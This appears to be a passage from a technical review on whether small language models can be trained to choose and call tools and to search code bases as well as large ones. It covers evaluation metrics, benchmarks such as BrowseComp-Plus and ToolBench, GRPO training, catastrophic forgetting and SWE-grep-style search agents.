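Precision is the share of returned files that are relevant, which is 3/4 or 75%. Recall is the share of relevant files that the agent returned, which is 3/5 or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

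F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If an agent returns all 500 files in a code base and only 5 are relevant, recall is 100% and precision is 1%. An ordinary average would give about 50%, but F1 is about 2%.

F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, although one kind of error may do much more harm than the other. If a search returns an extra file, the lead model uses some tokens reading it, but if the search misses a file, the model can end up fixing the wrong thing.

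None of these measures depends on the order of the results. For ranked lists, researchers often use nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. A relevant document at position *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) to the list's total, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. The score is this total divided by the total for the best possible list. Some versions also give more weight to more relevant documents.

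With five relevant files, the best possible list puts them all at the top and totals 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 2.95. If the agent puts its one wrong file last, its total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13 and its nDCG@10 is 0.72. If it puts the wrong file first, its total is 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 1.56 and its nDCG@10 is 0.53, although precision, recall and F1 are the same in both cases.

Adding six irrelevant files to the end of the better list leaves its nDCG@10 at 0.72 but cuts precision from 75% to 30%. nDCG therefore works well for results that a person reads from the top until they find what they need, but on its own it is a poor measure for a search agent whose lead model reads every file the agent returns.

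### Why use a fixed collection?

Recall requires a list of the relevant documents, and nobody has such a list for the live web. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions for agents that search the web, with answers that are short but hard to find. Search results change over time, and different teams may use different search services, so a difference between two agents' scores could come from the search service instead of the model.

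*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of these questions. The researchers used a model with web search to find supporting pages for each question. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and looking for replacements when they didn't. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler queries and added pages that a web search returned for them. The average question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

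With a fixed collection, researchers can change one component and keep the rest the same. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% for GPT-5 and from 14.6% to 35.4% for GPT-4.1. Two agents controlled by the same model could therefore easily differ by that much if they used different retrievers.

Some models were also tested with all the supporting documents provided, so they didn't have to search. Qwen3-32B then answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 10% when it had to find the documents itself using the better retriever. Most of its failures therefore came from the search rather than from misunderstanding the documents.

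BrowseComp-Plus scores the retrieved documents and the final answers separately. Recall is the share of supporting documents the agent found, while GPT-4.1 judges whether the final answer is correct. Higher recall doesn't always come with more correct answers. With the same retriever, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, at its highest reasoning setting, found 49% of the supporting documents and answered 35% of the questions correctly. The 120-billion-parameter version, at its medium setting, found 43% but answered 38% correctly.

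A specialised search model needs to be tested on both recall and success on the main task. Recall measures whether it finds the right files, but the lead model may be unable to use them or may not have needed them. Testing success on the main task shows whether the search helped, though the result also depends on the lead model.

Even with a fixed collection, the results depend on the tools the model is given. The search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, and adding a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added more than 9 million documents and found that the embedding model still did better than BM25. However, they tested this with only two language models, neither of which had answered more than about 10% of the questions correctly.

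Other researchers have adopted the design. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus and two related collections with the same tools and scoring rules, and one of the collections contains 6.1 million Wikipedia articles. But researchers don't always score answers the same way. *CAFE* (2026) reports exact match and F1 for a 7-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus. In question answering, these terms usually refer to the wording of the answer, not the set of files, so the results can't be compared directly with accuracy figures from a language-model judge.

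### Exact match and ranking scores

Tool selection is also a search problem, and the choice of score greatly affects the results. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used recall or nDCG over the top *K* tools, or measured whether all the necessary tools appeared among them. They instead used exact match, which counts a selection as correct only if it includes every necessary tool and no others.

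If a user asks for a flight and a hotel, a list of ten tools with the flight search first and the hotel search second gets perfect recall and nDCG scores. The same list fails under exact match because it includes eight unnecessary tools. Recall and nDCG are appropriate when another model will choose from the list, but they are not enough to evaluate a model that has to make the choice itself.

Exact match scores a selection with one mistake the same as no selection at all, so a model can improve considerably before its score rises. Scores also fall when requests need more tools. A model that is right about each tool 90% of the time, independently, succeeds on 90% of requests that need one tool but only 73% of those that need three.

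The score also depends on which tools are marked as correct. Zhou and colleagues found that the correct tools for each task in ToolBench, the collection they used, came from a single worked solution. Some of these tools were near-duplicates and others were unrelated to the user's request, so the researchers removed such tools before training and testing. This makes the test more reasonable, but their results cannot be compared with exact-match scores on the original answers.

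### What makes a comparison fair?

Beating a large model means less when that model is old. *GenesisFunc* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to call functions and compared it with several others, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o scored 83.9% on BFCL's non-live calls, but Qwen3-8B, the small model used as the starting point, scored 88.6% before the extra training. Beating GPT-4o on those calls is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, and no evidence that the trained model matches a current frontier model.

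A fair comparison also requires harnesses and prompts that suit both models equally well. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama-4-Maverick, the large model that had supplied their training examples, in four workflows. Its exact-match score ranged from 8.6% to 30.6%. In the workflow they had designed for their small models, it scored 10.1%, so testing it only there would have given about a third of its best score.

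Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, avoided this kind of difference by giving every model the same system prompt, tools and software. But identical prompts can still favour one model, as when the format instruction helped Qwen3-8B and hurt Qwen3-32B. It would be fairer to spend equal effort adapting the prompt to each model, using examples that are not in the test.

A small model can also gain an advantage from training on the tools it will be tested on. Xu and colleagues built their training conversations around 1,000 tools from BFCL's test set and then tested the model on BFCL, so it had already seen those tools, though not the test conversations. They label this result "in-domain" and also report results on two other benchmarks. The in-domain result is useful to a company whose tools rarely change, since it can train a model on those tools. The other benchmarks are a better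 guide to how the model will handle new tools.

Format errors also need separate treatment. Karmakar and Chatterjee accept only calls in the dedicated field that each model's software provides, and exclude models that write calls as ordinary text. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) instead attempts to parse several formats, then marks the content strictly. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports which parser it used for each model.

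Strict scoring shows how a model will perform with a developer's existing software. Tolerant scoring is better for comparing the models' choices of tool. A developer can often fix the format with a short instruction or constrained generation, but neither will correct a bad choice. In one test by Chen, Chen and Kong, a change of prompt made Qwen3-14B fail 48 items it had passed before. When the scorer accepted other labels for the function and its arguments, 35 of the 48 were correct.

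## Can a small model be trained to choose and call tools as well as a large one?

A small model can be trained to choose and call tools as well as a large one on tasks close to its training data. In several studies, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained for tool calling, beat much larger models that had no such training. These results are weaker evidence about current frontier models, because most of the large models tested were old.

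In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of tool selection. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose the tools needed for a request from a collection of 1,419. The models only had to name the tools, not fill in their arguments.

### Plan, retrieve and select

Suppose a user asks for a flight from San Francisco to New York and a hotel there. The workflow has three stages:

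1. In the plan stage, the model splits the request into substeps. Each is a short description of one thing a tool must do, such as "find a hotel in New York".
2. In the retrieve stage, BM25 scores every tool's documentation against each substep. The software discards tools that score 3 or less and keeps at most 15 of the rest.
3. In the select stage, the model reads the candidates for one substep and picks one of them.

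The final answer is the set of tools picked across all substeps. One model both plans and selects, with a different prompt for each task. Every call starts with a fresh context, so the context stays short however large the collection is.

The design assumes that one tool is enough for each substep and that no substep needs the result of another. The ToolBench requests used for training fit these assumptions, but many real tasks, such as looking up a contact and then sending them a message, don't.

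### Learning from a teacher's examples

The training data came from G3, a part of ToolBench with 21,361 requests, each with a list of correct tools. To remove tools that weren't needed for a request, the researchers first kept any tool whose documentation shared a meaningful word with the request. The teacher model, Llama-4-Maverick, then judged the rest.

Maverick also split each request into substeps, one for each correct tool, and wrote brief reasoning for each plan and selection. Because it was given the correct tools when it split the requests, its reasoning from that step would have revealed the answers. The researchers therefore discarded that reasoning and had Maverick write a new justification from the request and the substeps.

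Fine-tuning on about 19,800 planning examples and 38,300 selection examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's exact-match score on the test requests from 20.5% to 36.2%.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

A fine-tuned model imitates its teacher's plans. In reinforcement learning it tries its own, and a formula scores them. Zhou and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. It works as follows:

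1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Here it gave 16 answers to each prompt.
2. A reward formula gives each answer a score *r*.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the others in its group. If the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer's advantage is *A* = (*r* − μ)/σ.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

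The researchers repeated this for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step. For selection, the reward is 1 for exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a model that almost never succeeds needs fine-tuning first.

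GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the model. Let *q* be an answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. As Xu and colleagues set out in their own use of the method, the algorithm maximises the average of

min(*qA*, clip(*q*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where "clip" keeps *q* between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good answer more than 20% likelier than it was.

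Planning is harder to score than selection because nobody has labelled the correct plans. Zhou and colleagues instead scored a plan by what BM25 found with it. Their software takes the substeps in order and matches each one to the highest-ranked correct tool in its results that no earlier substep has claimed. Suppose a request has *N* correct tools, the plan has *n* substeps, and *m* of those find a match, at ranks ρ₁ to ρₘ. Then

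precision = *m*/*n*

recall = (1/ρ₁ + … + 1/ρₘ)/*N*

and the reward is the F1 of the two. The table applies this to four possible plans for the flight and the hotel.

| Plan | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight (correct tool ranked 1st), hotel (2nd), weather (no match) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Flight (1st), hotel (2nd) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Flight (1st), hotel (1st) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
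| One substep for both (flight tool 1st) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The model gets a higher reward if it drops the useless weather step, keeps the two requests apart, and words the hotel step so that BM25 ranks the right tool first. When the researchers replaced BM25 with an embedding retriever trained on ToolBench, success rose for all three models without retraining, so the model does not seem to depend on BM25.

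### Results on ToolBench

The researchers scored 2,124 test requests by exact match.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 37.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, best of four prompted workflows | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.5% |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both helped. Reinforcement learning alone brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 35.7%, about the same as fine-tuning alone, and combining them added more than 5 points. Training also mattered more than size for planning. When paired with the same trained selector, Maverick did worse as the planner than even the untrained Qwen3-8B.

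The comparison with Maverick is less impressive than the difference in size suggests. Meta released Maverick in April 2025, 18 months before the study. Maverick uses only 17 billion of its 402 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about twice as much computation per token as the largest Qwen3 model in the study. The researchers say earlier work on tool selection relied on commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT, but they didn't test any commercial models themselves.

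Maverick was also the teacher, and it helped to decide which tools counted as correct. A student can outperform its teacher because the teacher was given the correct tools when it wrote the examples, and because reinforcement learning scored the student against the answer key. The small models trained on about 20,000 requests from the same collection as the test, so they could also learn its conventions, such as how many tools a typical request needs. Maverick had at most a few examples in its prompt, and a model that doesn't know the conventions can lose many points under exact match.

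The best model failed on 58.5% of the requests. The training requests had an average of about 2.6 correct tools each. If the test requests were similar and errors were independent, a 41.5% success rate would mean the model got each tool right about 72% of the time. That may be good enough to suggest tools to another model, but not to choose them unsupervised. The researchers say they have not validated the models for agents whose actions have real consequences.

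### Do the skills transfer to other tools?

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on four other collections without further training.

| Collection | Requests | Maverick, best workflow | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G2 | 7,238 | 20.8% | 11.2% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla | 598 | 16.0% | 8.0% | 29.9% |
| CRAFT | 654 | 47.9% | 53.4% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench | 103 | 80.6% | 55.3% | 72.8% |

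ToolBench G2 is the closest to the training data because its tools come from the same online marketplace, though about 91% of them are new. The collection is eight times larger, which helps explain why the trained model's score fell from 41.5% to 25.8%.

Gorilla and CRAFT come from other sources, but each of their requests needs only one tool, so they test tool selection and not planning. The gains on these two benchmarks are good evidence that skill at selection transfers. However, the untrained Qwen3-8B already scored higher than Maverick on CRAFT, so training explains only part of the trained model's lead there.

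On TaskBench, the only test of planning outside ToolBench, the large model succeeded on 80.6% of the 103 requests and the trained small model on 72.8%. That gap is eight requests and could easily be chance. Training raised the small model's total by 18 requests. The large model did best when it searched repeatedly without first writing a plan, and the researchers suggest that planning requires some knowledge of the subject.

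### What if the large model is trained too?

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same data. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their test covers arguments as well as tool names. The table gives exact-match scores on xLAM, a collection of single-turn requests that often need several calls.

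| Parameters | Untrained | Fine-tuned on xLAM | Fine-tuned on Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.0% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 68.1% | 87.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 billion | 76.6% | 88.0% | 68.4% |
| 8 billion | 75.3% | 87.7% | 74.4% |
| 14 billion | 77.8% | 89.7% | 76.7% |
| 32 billion | 78.3% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

Model size made little difference to scores once every model had been trained on the same kind of request. Training on xLAM narrowed the range of scores from 12 points to 4, and the smallest model, once trained, scored 7 points higher than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model.

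Glaive consists mostly of conversations in which the assistant makes one call or none. Training on it lowered the two smallest models' xLAM scores by more than 20 points but did not lower the largest model's, as the last column shows. Small models therefore seem to depend more than large ones on training data that resembles the requests they will receive. Training on a mixture of three collections avoided the drop and gave the smallest model 77.2% on xLAM.

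Fine-tuning was the best method in 15 of 18 comparisons on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, GRPO was best in 29 of 54, but its average lead over fine-tuning was less than a point. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Laskar and colleagues rarely found that combining the two worked best. The results may differ because Laskar and colleagues split the data evenly between the two stages to keep the total equal, while the ToolBench study used the same requests for both. All six models are from one family, so the pattern may not hold for other families.

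### The 350-million-parameter result

A far smaller model appears to have done even better on ToolBench. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, with a single pass through 187,542 ToolBench examples. They report that it passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, against 26.00% for ChatGPT and 2.73% for Claude. The best of the other models, the 7-billion-parameter ToolLLaMA, passed 30.18%.

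These other models are the ones tested in the 2023 paper that introduced ToolBench. The study appeared in December 2025 but includes no large model from 2024 or 2025, so it can't show that a tiny model outperforms current large models.

The scoring is also much looser than exact match. ChatGPT judged whether each attempt adequately addressed the request, and nobody ran the tools, so a call that would fail in practice could pass. The small model had learned to write attempts in ToolBench's format, while Jhandi and colleagues say that the general models struggled with the format and wrote long explanations where a call was required. Claude's 2.73% probably reflects these formatting problems more than an inability to choose tools.

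The model's scores are also suspiciously even. It passed between 74.0% and 80.5% of requests in all six parts of the test, including 79.0% of those with unfamiliar tools. In the hardest part, where ChatGPT's score fell to 5.0%, it passed 80.0%. The researchers attribute this to general skill, but it would also happen if the judge mostly rewarded attempts that looked right. They acknowledge that the close link between the training data and the scoring leaves performance on new tools in doubt. Although the study is good evidence that a very small model can learn a format, it is weak evidence that the model can complete the tasks.

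### What better training data adds

Models need varied examples to learn from, and real ones are expensive to collect. Xu and colleagues built GenesisFunc, a system that generates them. It uses four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- One selects the tools for a conversation and adds similar-looking ones that the model should not call.
- Another keeps a record of earlier conversations so that new ones cover different situations.
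- Another chooses the calls and varies which optional arguments they contain.
- The last picks the best of four candidate conversations.

Fixed rules and GPT-4o then checked the results, and people spent about 15 hours reviewing the doubtful cases. The finished set has 4,500 conversations, including 500 special cases such as requests that no tool can handle. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on this set took about half an hour on one GPU.

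Training raised the model's BFCL score from 88.6% to 93.3% for non-live calls and from 77.8% to 83.8% for live ones, though the training conversations used BFCL's own tools. The improvement generalised to tests with other tools, with scores rising from 55.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank and from 64.9% to 73.6% on the ordinary tasks in ACEBench. The trained model beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on API-Bank (51.5% for GPT-4o) but not on the ACEBench tasks (82.6%).

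Varying the training conversations seems to matter more than checking them once they are finished. Going from one conversation per tool to five helped a lot, while going from five to ten helped only a little. Xu and colleagues report a significant drop when they removed the agent that keeps conversations different, but skipping the checks on finished conversations lowered the score by less than a point. When they added ACEBench's own tools to the training set, the average ACEBench score rose from 78.6% to 81.9% and the BFCL score fell by less than a point. A company could probably add its own tools in the same way.

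They also tried GRPO with a reward that gives partial credit. A call earns 1 point for a valid structure and up to 3 for correctness, depending on whether only the tool name is right, some arguments are right too, or the whole call is right. With partial credit, a group of 16 wrong answers can still contain better and worse ones for the model to learn from. Using GRPO only on the multi-turn conversations, after fine-tuning on the rest, raised the multi-turn score on ACEBench from 65% to 70%.

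### Shortening the list of tools

Some failures that look like a lack of skill come from giving the model too many tools. In *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training* (2026), the software engineer Vincent Caldeira tested this with models running on local machines. Caldeira combined all the functions from one part of BFCL into a catalogue of 443 tools, then ran 200 requests both with the full catalogue and with only about ten tools picked by a retriever. The table shows how often each model named the right tool.

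| Model | About ten retrieved tools | All 443 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5% | 2.5% |

The schemas for all 443 tools took up about 60,000 tokens, and those for the shortlist took up 1,400. With the full catalogue, the small Llama models usually failed to produce a valid call, while Qwen mostly called the wrong function. With the shortlist, the small Llama models stopped making invalid calls.

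Retrieval removed nearly all of the size advantage in naming tools. With the same shortlist, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models differed by two requests out of 200. Caldeira emphasises that the small model with a shortlist beat the large model without one, but this comparison is less useful because a developer could give the large model the shortlist too.

According to Caldeira, retrieval did little to improve the arguments passed to tools, so a model could still choose the right tool and call it incorrectly. Retrieval was also unusually easy on this catalogue because BFCL's requests often share words with the tool names. In a company, a tool might be called `case_update_v3` while users describe what it does in entirely different words.

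A short list of candidate tools is not always enough. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-8B was given at most 15 candidates at once and still succeeded on only 20.5% of requests. Those requests needed several tools, so the model also had to work out how many to look for. Training seems to help most with such requests, while a good retriever may be enough for those that need one tool.

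### Changing the prompt or the schema

Another way to avoid training is to change how the model receives its tool schemas. Many models have a native mode for function calling, in which special markers separate the schemas and calls from ordinary text. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) instead put the schemas in ordinary instructions and asked for a list of calls in plain text. A small model wrote only this list, and a separate model wrote the answer for the user.

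With this method, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the non-live part of BFCL. Claude used its native mode in this comparison.

| Kind of request | Qwen3-4B, native | Qwen3-4B, new method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, native |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool offered, one call needed | 75.3% | 96.0% | 72.6% |
| Several tools offered, one call needed | 96.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| One tool offered, several calls needed | 92.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
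| Several tools offered, several calls needed | 90.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

Nearly all of the gain is in the first row, where only one tool is available. A mismatch in how the models write argument values is a more likely explanation than Claude being unable to use a single tool, since it can pick one out of several.

Taheri and colleagues designed the prompt to fix such mismatches. It included an instruction to copy the format of the example values in each schema, so that the model would write "Paris, France" instead of "Paris" where the example included a country. They developed these hints by testing repeatedly on BFCL itself, and didn't give them to the large models. The result shows how much a prompt can matter, but not that a 4-billion-parameter model is better than Claude at calling tools.

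The new method didn't help every model. On the live part of BFCL, Phi-4 Mini scored 44.3% with it and 62.5% with an ordinary prompt. Letting the model reason before it answered often mattered more. On the live part, reasoning first raised the score of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 22.9% to 57.7%.

The paper also reports that storing parameters at about 4 bits barely harms models that reason first but badly harms others. One of its examples, Gemma-3 12B's drop from 91.3% to 69.0%, is an averaging mistake. The 4-bit model has no result for one of the four kinds of request, and 69.0% is the average if the missing score counts as 0. On the other three, it scored within a point of the original. The smallest Qwen3 model did fall sharply without reasoning, from 62.3% to 16.8%, and its results are complete.

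Developers can also rename the tools. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models often call plausible tool names that aren't in the schema. Its method, PA-Tool, generates several candidate names for each tool and keeps the one that seems to best match the model's original training. This improved results by up to 17% and reduced errors from mismatched names by 80%. The harness would only need to translate the new names back before it runs a call.

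### What a model can lose in training

Training on one narrow job can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), which describes a family of robot vision-language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, reports this problem in a model fine-tuned on function calls. The model became much better at choosing functions and arguments, but lost so much general ability that it could handle only function calls. The paper reports that a model kept its general conversational ability when the training data also included GPT-4o's ordinary replies to requests unrelated to the functions. It gives no figures for the original loss and doesn't specify the model's size, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

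In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of general ability. They trained two models with about 4 billion active parameters to memorise a fixed catalogue of 23 industrial tools, so the prompt no longer needed their schemas. The prompt shrank from about 2,400 tokens to 128, and the trained models chose tools better than an untrained model given the full catalogue in its prompt. But on 100 general multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 84% to between 67% and 69% for Gemma and from 75% to 46% for Qwen3. The developer would also have to retrain the models whenever the catalogue changed.

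Fine-tuning doesn't always cause much forgetting. The model that Xu and colleagues trained with LoRA performed about as well as the original on most of five general tests. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model learned to write code for a specialised algebra program and lost at most 2.6 points on three general tests. That study and Shemla and colleagues both used QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a quantised model, yet their losses differed, so the training method alone doesn't determine the loss. The amount of change to the model may also matter, since the added parameters were about 0.5% of the total for the algebra model, 0.63% for Gemma and 1.62% for Qwen3, and the losses rose in the same order. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on agent tasks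 improved some general abilities and reduced others, depending on the type of data.

A model can also lose its ability to call tools when it is trained for something else. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a model whose BFCL score fell from 89.4% to nearly zero after heavy training in theorem proving. Training on only 100 examples of tool use, all from theorem proving, restored much of its general tool calling. The ability had apparently become inactive rather than been erased, which would also explain why a modest change to the training data could help Pelican-VL.

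Mixing in general data doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities, though. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to control a robot cut its score on an object-recognition test from 88.9% to 0.04%. An equal mix of robot and general data didn't prevent the loss. Robot movements are much less like ordinary text than function calls are, so this may be an extreme case.

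A model that only fills in calls at one call site can lose a lot of general knowledge and still do its job. The loss matters more when a request combines the trained skill with an ordinary one. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which measured an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities after fine-tuning, gives the example of a maths problem with an instruction to answer only in lowercase letters. A model trained on maths may solve the problem but not follow the instruction. A tool-calling model could fail in the same way if asked to check the price of a flight but not book it.

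## Can a small model be trained to search as well as a large one?

A search agent is slow because it runs a model again after every search. The agent that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues built averaged 107 seconds per query, against less than a second for ordinary embedding search. That average covers Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a benchmark of business documents, where Opus took 136.3 seconds per query and gained 4.9 nDCG@10 points, while gpt-oss-120b took 78.6 seconds and gained 2.0. The paper also reports a gain of 8.7 points, but that figure is for Opus averaged over two benchmarks, so it comes from a different set of runs than the 107-second average.

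In *Question's Gambit* (2026), a search agent running on GPT-5.5 took a median of 98 seconds and cost about $0.55 per question on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of its mistakes came from poor choices about what to read. Of its 79 wrong answers, 44 were cases where the right document was among the search results but the agent never looked at it, and only 3 were cases where the search never found the document.

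Coding agents also spend much of their effort searching. *FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 bug-fixing runs by GPT-5.4. Reading and searching took up 56% of the model's tool-use turns and 46.5% of its tokens. The median run had six turns of exploration before the first edit.

Small models can learn to do much of this work. Training makes models with 4 to 14 billion parameters much more reliable at finding the right parts of a code base, and in one harness a 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-5.4. The main benefit for the lead model so far has been lower cost, with mostly small gains in the number of problems it solves.

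### The SWE-grep design

Several newer models follow the design of SWE-grep, which Cognition introduced in October 2025. Pan and colleagues wanted to reduce waiting. An ordinary search agent often takes 10 to 20 turns, and each turn adds a round trip between the user's machine and the server that runs the model. SWE-grep avoids most of these trips by running eight searches at once and taking at most four turns. In Cognition's tests, going from four simultaneous searches to eight cut the number of turns from six to four without making the results worse.

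The model has a few tools for looking at code, including a file reader, grep, and glob, which finds files whose names match a pattern. The small set makes the model safe to run and lets it work on different operating systems.

SWE-grep returns a list of files and line ranges instead of a summary of what it found. Pan and colleagues prefer a list because a fast model's summary can contain a wrong conclusion that misleads the lead model, and because a program can score a list much more easily than free text.

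The reward is the average of two scores, one for files and one for lines. Each is a weighted version of F1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. Cognition used β = 0.5, which gives more weight to precision. The weighted score is 0.71 if precision is 75% and recall is 60%, and 0.63 if precision is 60% and recall is 75%. F1 is 0.67 in both cases. Cognition chose this weighting because irrelevant code in the lead model's context did more harm than missing code, which the lead model could usually find with a few more searches.

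Cognition trained SWE-grep with a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, then distilled it into the faster SWE-grep-mini and trained that model further. Small models quickly learned to use all eight searches but often ran duplicates. Cognition therefore adjusted the size of each update by the average number of calls per turn, so that the model first learned to use a few searches well.

### One search, turn by turn

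Zhang and colleagues describe a bug in fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps, that made it fail with the error "Is a directory" when it downloaded certificates from Amazon's S3 storage. Their own search model returned the locations in step 4. The earlier steps illustrate how a search in SWE-grep's format could reach those locations.

1. The model receives the bug report and a list of the top-level folders. It runs several searches at once: a glob search for file names containing "s3", and grep searches for "download", "decrypt" and "import" in the folder that handles certificates.
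2. Three files look promising. The model reads all three at once and searches for other code that calls the download function.
3. The download code opens a local file for every item in storage, including items that only stand for folders. The model checks the remaining results and finds no better candidates.
4. The model stops searching and returns three locations: lines 97 to 116 of the file that handles S3 storage, lines 11 to 154 of the one that imports certificates, and lines 31 to 62 of the one that handles encryption.

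The lead model, GPT-5.4, then fixed the bug by adding a check that skips the folder items. It used 302,800 tokens with the search model, compared with 560,800 in a failed attempt without it.

### How the open models were trained

Cognition has not released SWE-grep's training data, but three research groups published similar models in 2026 with enough detail to compare them. All three started from Qwen3 models.

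In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters. CodeScout uses only a Unix terminal and a function for submitting its answer, while earlier systems relied on special tools for analysing one programming language. The training set had about 39,000 bug reports from 128 code bases, none of which appeared in the tests. The correct answer was the set of files, modules and functions that the human fix had changed, and the reward was the sum of the F1 scores at those three levels.

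The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, so Sutawika and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 4,000 perfect searches by the trained 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the largest model gradually stopped using most terminal commands and came to rely on two, one for searching text and one for printing lines.

FastContext, from Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has three tools, which read files, match file names and search text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,954 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6. About a third of the examples taught the first round of searches, a third covered whole searches, and a third taught the models to give precise locations at the end. They then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on 400 bug reports, rewarding it for correct files and lines, with a bonus for making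 four to six calls at once. Sutawika and colleagues tried a similar bonus for CodeScout, but it made the results worse, so they asked for simultaneous calls in the prompt instead.

In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the same limits as SWE-grep. They pointed out that the files changed in a fix are an incomplete answer key, because a programmer may have to read other files to understand the problem. They therefore searched 67,074 recorded runs of coding agents for files that an agent had opened and then reasoned about. A language model removed the files that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers added the rest to the answer key.

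CodeGrep's reward is the weighted F1 score for files. Earlier versions also rewarded correct line ranges, but the lead model's editing tool used only the file names. Removing line ranges from the reward raised the median file score from 0.556 to 0.714, so rewarding them seems to have diverted the model's training from finding files.

### Do they find the right code?

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks based on real bug reports from public code bases. A coding agent normally solves a task if its fix makes the project's tests pass. To test searching alone, researchers instead compare the locations the model returns with those changed in the human fix. The table gives F1 scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

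| Search model | Harness | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | CodeScout | 49.7 | 13.3 |
| CodeScout-4B | CodeScout | 68.5 | 36.8 |
| CodeScout-14B | CodeScout | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5 | CodeScout, with reminder | 78.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CodeScout, with reminder | 82.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | FastContext | 62.6 | 37.8 |
| FastContext-4B | FastContext | 71.5 | 38.5 |
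| FastContext-30B | FastContext | 73.7 | 40.7 |
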